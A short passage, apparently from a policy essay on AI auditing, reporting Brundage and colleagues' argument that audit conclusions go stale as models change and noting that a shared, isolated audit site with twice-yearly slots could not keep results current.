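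Brundage and colleagues say that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the model and the software around it change. They want conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and automated monitoring to run between deeper reviews. A developer with two slots a year at a shared site could change its model many times between them. To keep the results current, the site would need a live connection to the developer's systems, which an isolated core cannot have.
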